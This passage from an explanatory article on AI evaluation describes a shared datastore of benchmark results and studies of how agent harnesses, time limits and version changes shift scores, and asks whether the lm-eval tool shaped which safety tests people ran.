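- the generation settings, such as temperature
- the scores, with an explanation of how to read them

Contributors to EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* can add the model's response to every prompt. One record lists an accuracy of 3.8% for xAI's Grok 2 on GAIA, a test for agents. The tester was Arcadia Impact, an outside organisation, which used version 0.3.87 of Inspect. The old disputes over MMLU scores would have been much shorter if every score had come with this much detail.

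The project supplies converters for lm-eval, HELM and Inspect output, so lm-eval users can contribute without writing records by hand. IBM Research says the database holds about 230,000 evaluation results. It also reports more than 22,000 "model results" across 2,200 benchmarks, but doesn't explain how the two counts relate. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Yifan Mai of HELM are both on the project's author list, so people from two of the older programs helped shape the format.

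Converting a file can't restore information that the tester never saved. For example, if an lm-eval user didn't save the outputs, the converted record won't contain them. Contributors may leave fields blank, and many have had to. Model developers named the platform that served their model in only 2% of cases, and disclosed important settings such as temperature less than a quarter of the time. A common format also doesn't make two scores comparable. The database could hold Mistral-7B's MMLU scores in both the hybrid and lettered formats, but a reader would still have to notice that the formats differ.

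When IBM's researchers and their partners reran models on HELM's tasks, their results mostly matched the official ones, and they traced the exceptions to faults in procedure. This is encouraging for text benchmarks, but the format only partly supports tests in which several agents work together, and those tests have more settings to record.

### Whether the old problem returns with agents

An agent's score depends on both the model and the agent harness, which determines what tools the model gets, how much of the history it sees and when it has to stop. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that moving from models to whole systems introduces "a lot more sources of variance".

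Some early measurements showed alarming gaps, as large as those that once separated MMLU scores. Epoch AI measured the 15-point shift mentioned earlier for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, and The Decoder reports a shift of up to 11 points for GPT-5. An audit cited in Hugging Face's guide found that OpenAI models lost up to 29.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work at a command line, when the auditors replaced OpenAI's own agent harness, Codex, with Terminus-2.

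Studies from late 2026 suggest that the usual effect is smaller.

| | *InfoOrgBench* | *What Does a Harness Buy?* | *OfficePrism* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Sorting records into folders | Mainly repairing software | Office requests in Chinese |
| Tasks | 150 | 492 repairs, plus two other benchmarks | 420 |
| What varied | 9 models, 5 agent harnesses | 7 models, 3 agent harnesses | Models, agent harnesses and how the agent finds its tools, in 124 combinations |
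| Result | Each agent harness shifts scores by less than 1 point on average; models' averages span 27 | 8 of 12 differences between agent harnesses are within 5 points | Pass rates run from 22.6% to 76.4% |

The averages in *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) hide some variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 52.5 out of 100 in Codex and 57.9 in another agent harness, Pi. It beat Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in two of the five harnesses and lost in the other three. GPT-6.1 Sol came first in all five, with scores between 80.9 and 83.2. Switching harnesses therefore reversed a small lead but not a large one, much as with prompt formats. Ou and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

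Liu and Han accounted for chance by rerunning the same model in the same agent harness. On the 45 hardest repairs, switching agent harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with no change. On the larger set of repairs, the average difference between Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

They also found exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, an agent harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard repairs. That gap was the largest of 21 comparisons on only 45 tasks, so it is probably an overestimate, although OpenCode was ahead in both of its runs. An agent harness that suits one model can handicap another,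 so testing with only one may give misleading results for some models.

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) reports a wide range of results, but the range combines the effects of models, agent harnesses and tool displays, so it can't show how much the agent harness matters. A more useful comparison in the paper covers 50 pairs of runs in which the model and agent harness stayed the same, but the agent either saw every tool in advance or had to search for the ones it needed. The agent scored higher with searching in 30 pairs and lower in 19, with one tie. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that either display is better overall.

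Differences in method could explain why some studies find large effects and others small ones. Averaging over many models cancels effects that point in opposite directions. A single run adds noise, and Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The quality of the connection between the agent harness and the benchmark matters even more. In another study they cite, the same agent harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

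Time limits also affect scores. The gap on Terminal-Bench shrank when the auditors allowed more time per task, so speed accounted for much of it. OfficePrism records a crash as a failed task, while Liu and Han exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults, so an unreliable agent harness would score lower in OfficePrism. Either rule can be right, depending on whether the reader wants to know about the model's ability or the whole product's reliability.

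Different tasks may need different things from an agent harness. Moving a few dozen files takes only simple tools, so a more sophisticated harness can help little. A long repair can fill the model's context window, and the harness then has to select what to keep.

Version changes are likely to cause as much trouble as they did with lm-eval. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular agent harnesses have more than two releases a day. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* added tools, skills or helper agents to a set-up in stages while leaving the model unchanged, and found that agents could start failing tasks they had previously solved. A score labelled only with "SWE-bench Verified" and a model's name therefore leaves out as much as one labelled "MMLU" did in 2023. Readers also need the version of the agent harness, the limits on time and tokens, and preferably the result of a rerun.

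### Whether lm-eval held safety testing back

lm-eval's popularity may have drawn effort towards static tests. TruthfulQA is consistent with this, because its easy-to-run multiple-choice versions largely displaced the original test with written answers. In 2023, a small developer who wanted a safety score could get the multiple-choice one with a single command, while no equally convenient tool existed for testing agents.

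That history shows that convenience influenced which tests people ran, but not that they would have built agent tests otherwise. Multiple-choice questions are easy to write and to score with any program, and many open models of 2023 were too weak to do much as agents. Many people who could afford to run TruthfulQA could not have afforded the sandboxes and millions of tokens that agent tests need.

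The other reading is that lm-eval served research on base models while safety testing developed separately. The dates support this for the specialist groups. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI began testing frontier systems in November 2023. It released Inspect six months later. EleutherAI had started lm-eval more than three years before that testing began. When Apollo adopted Inspect, it replaced its own framework, not lm-eval. Neither group appears to have delayed agent testing because lm-eval couldn't do it.

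The tools for safety testing and general benchmarking were never completely separate. UK AISI worked with EleutherAI on *Deep Ignorance*, which used lm-eval to check whether filtering the training data had side effects on the models. Testing whether an agent built on one of those models could look up the filtered-out biology and use it would have required tools for the agent, a sandbox and a record of each step.
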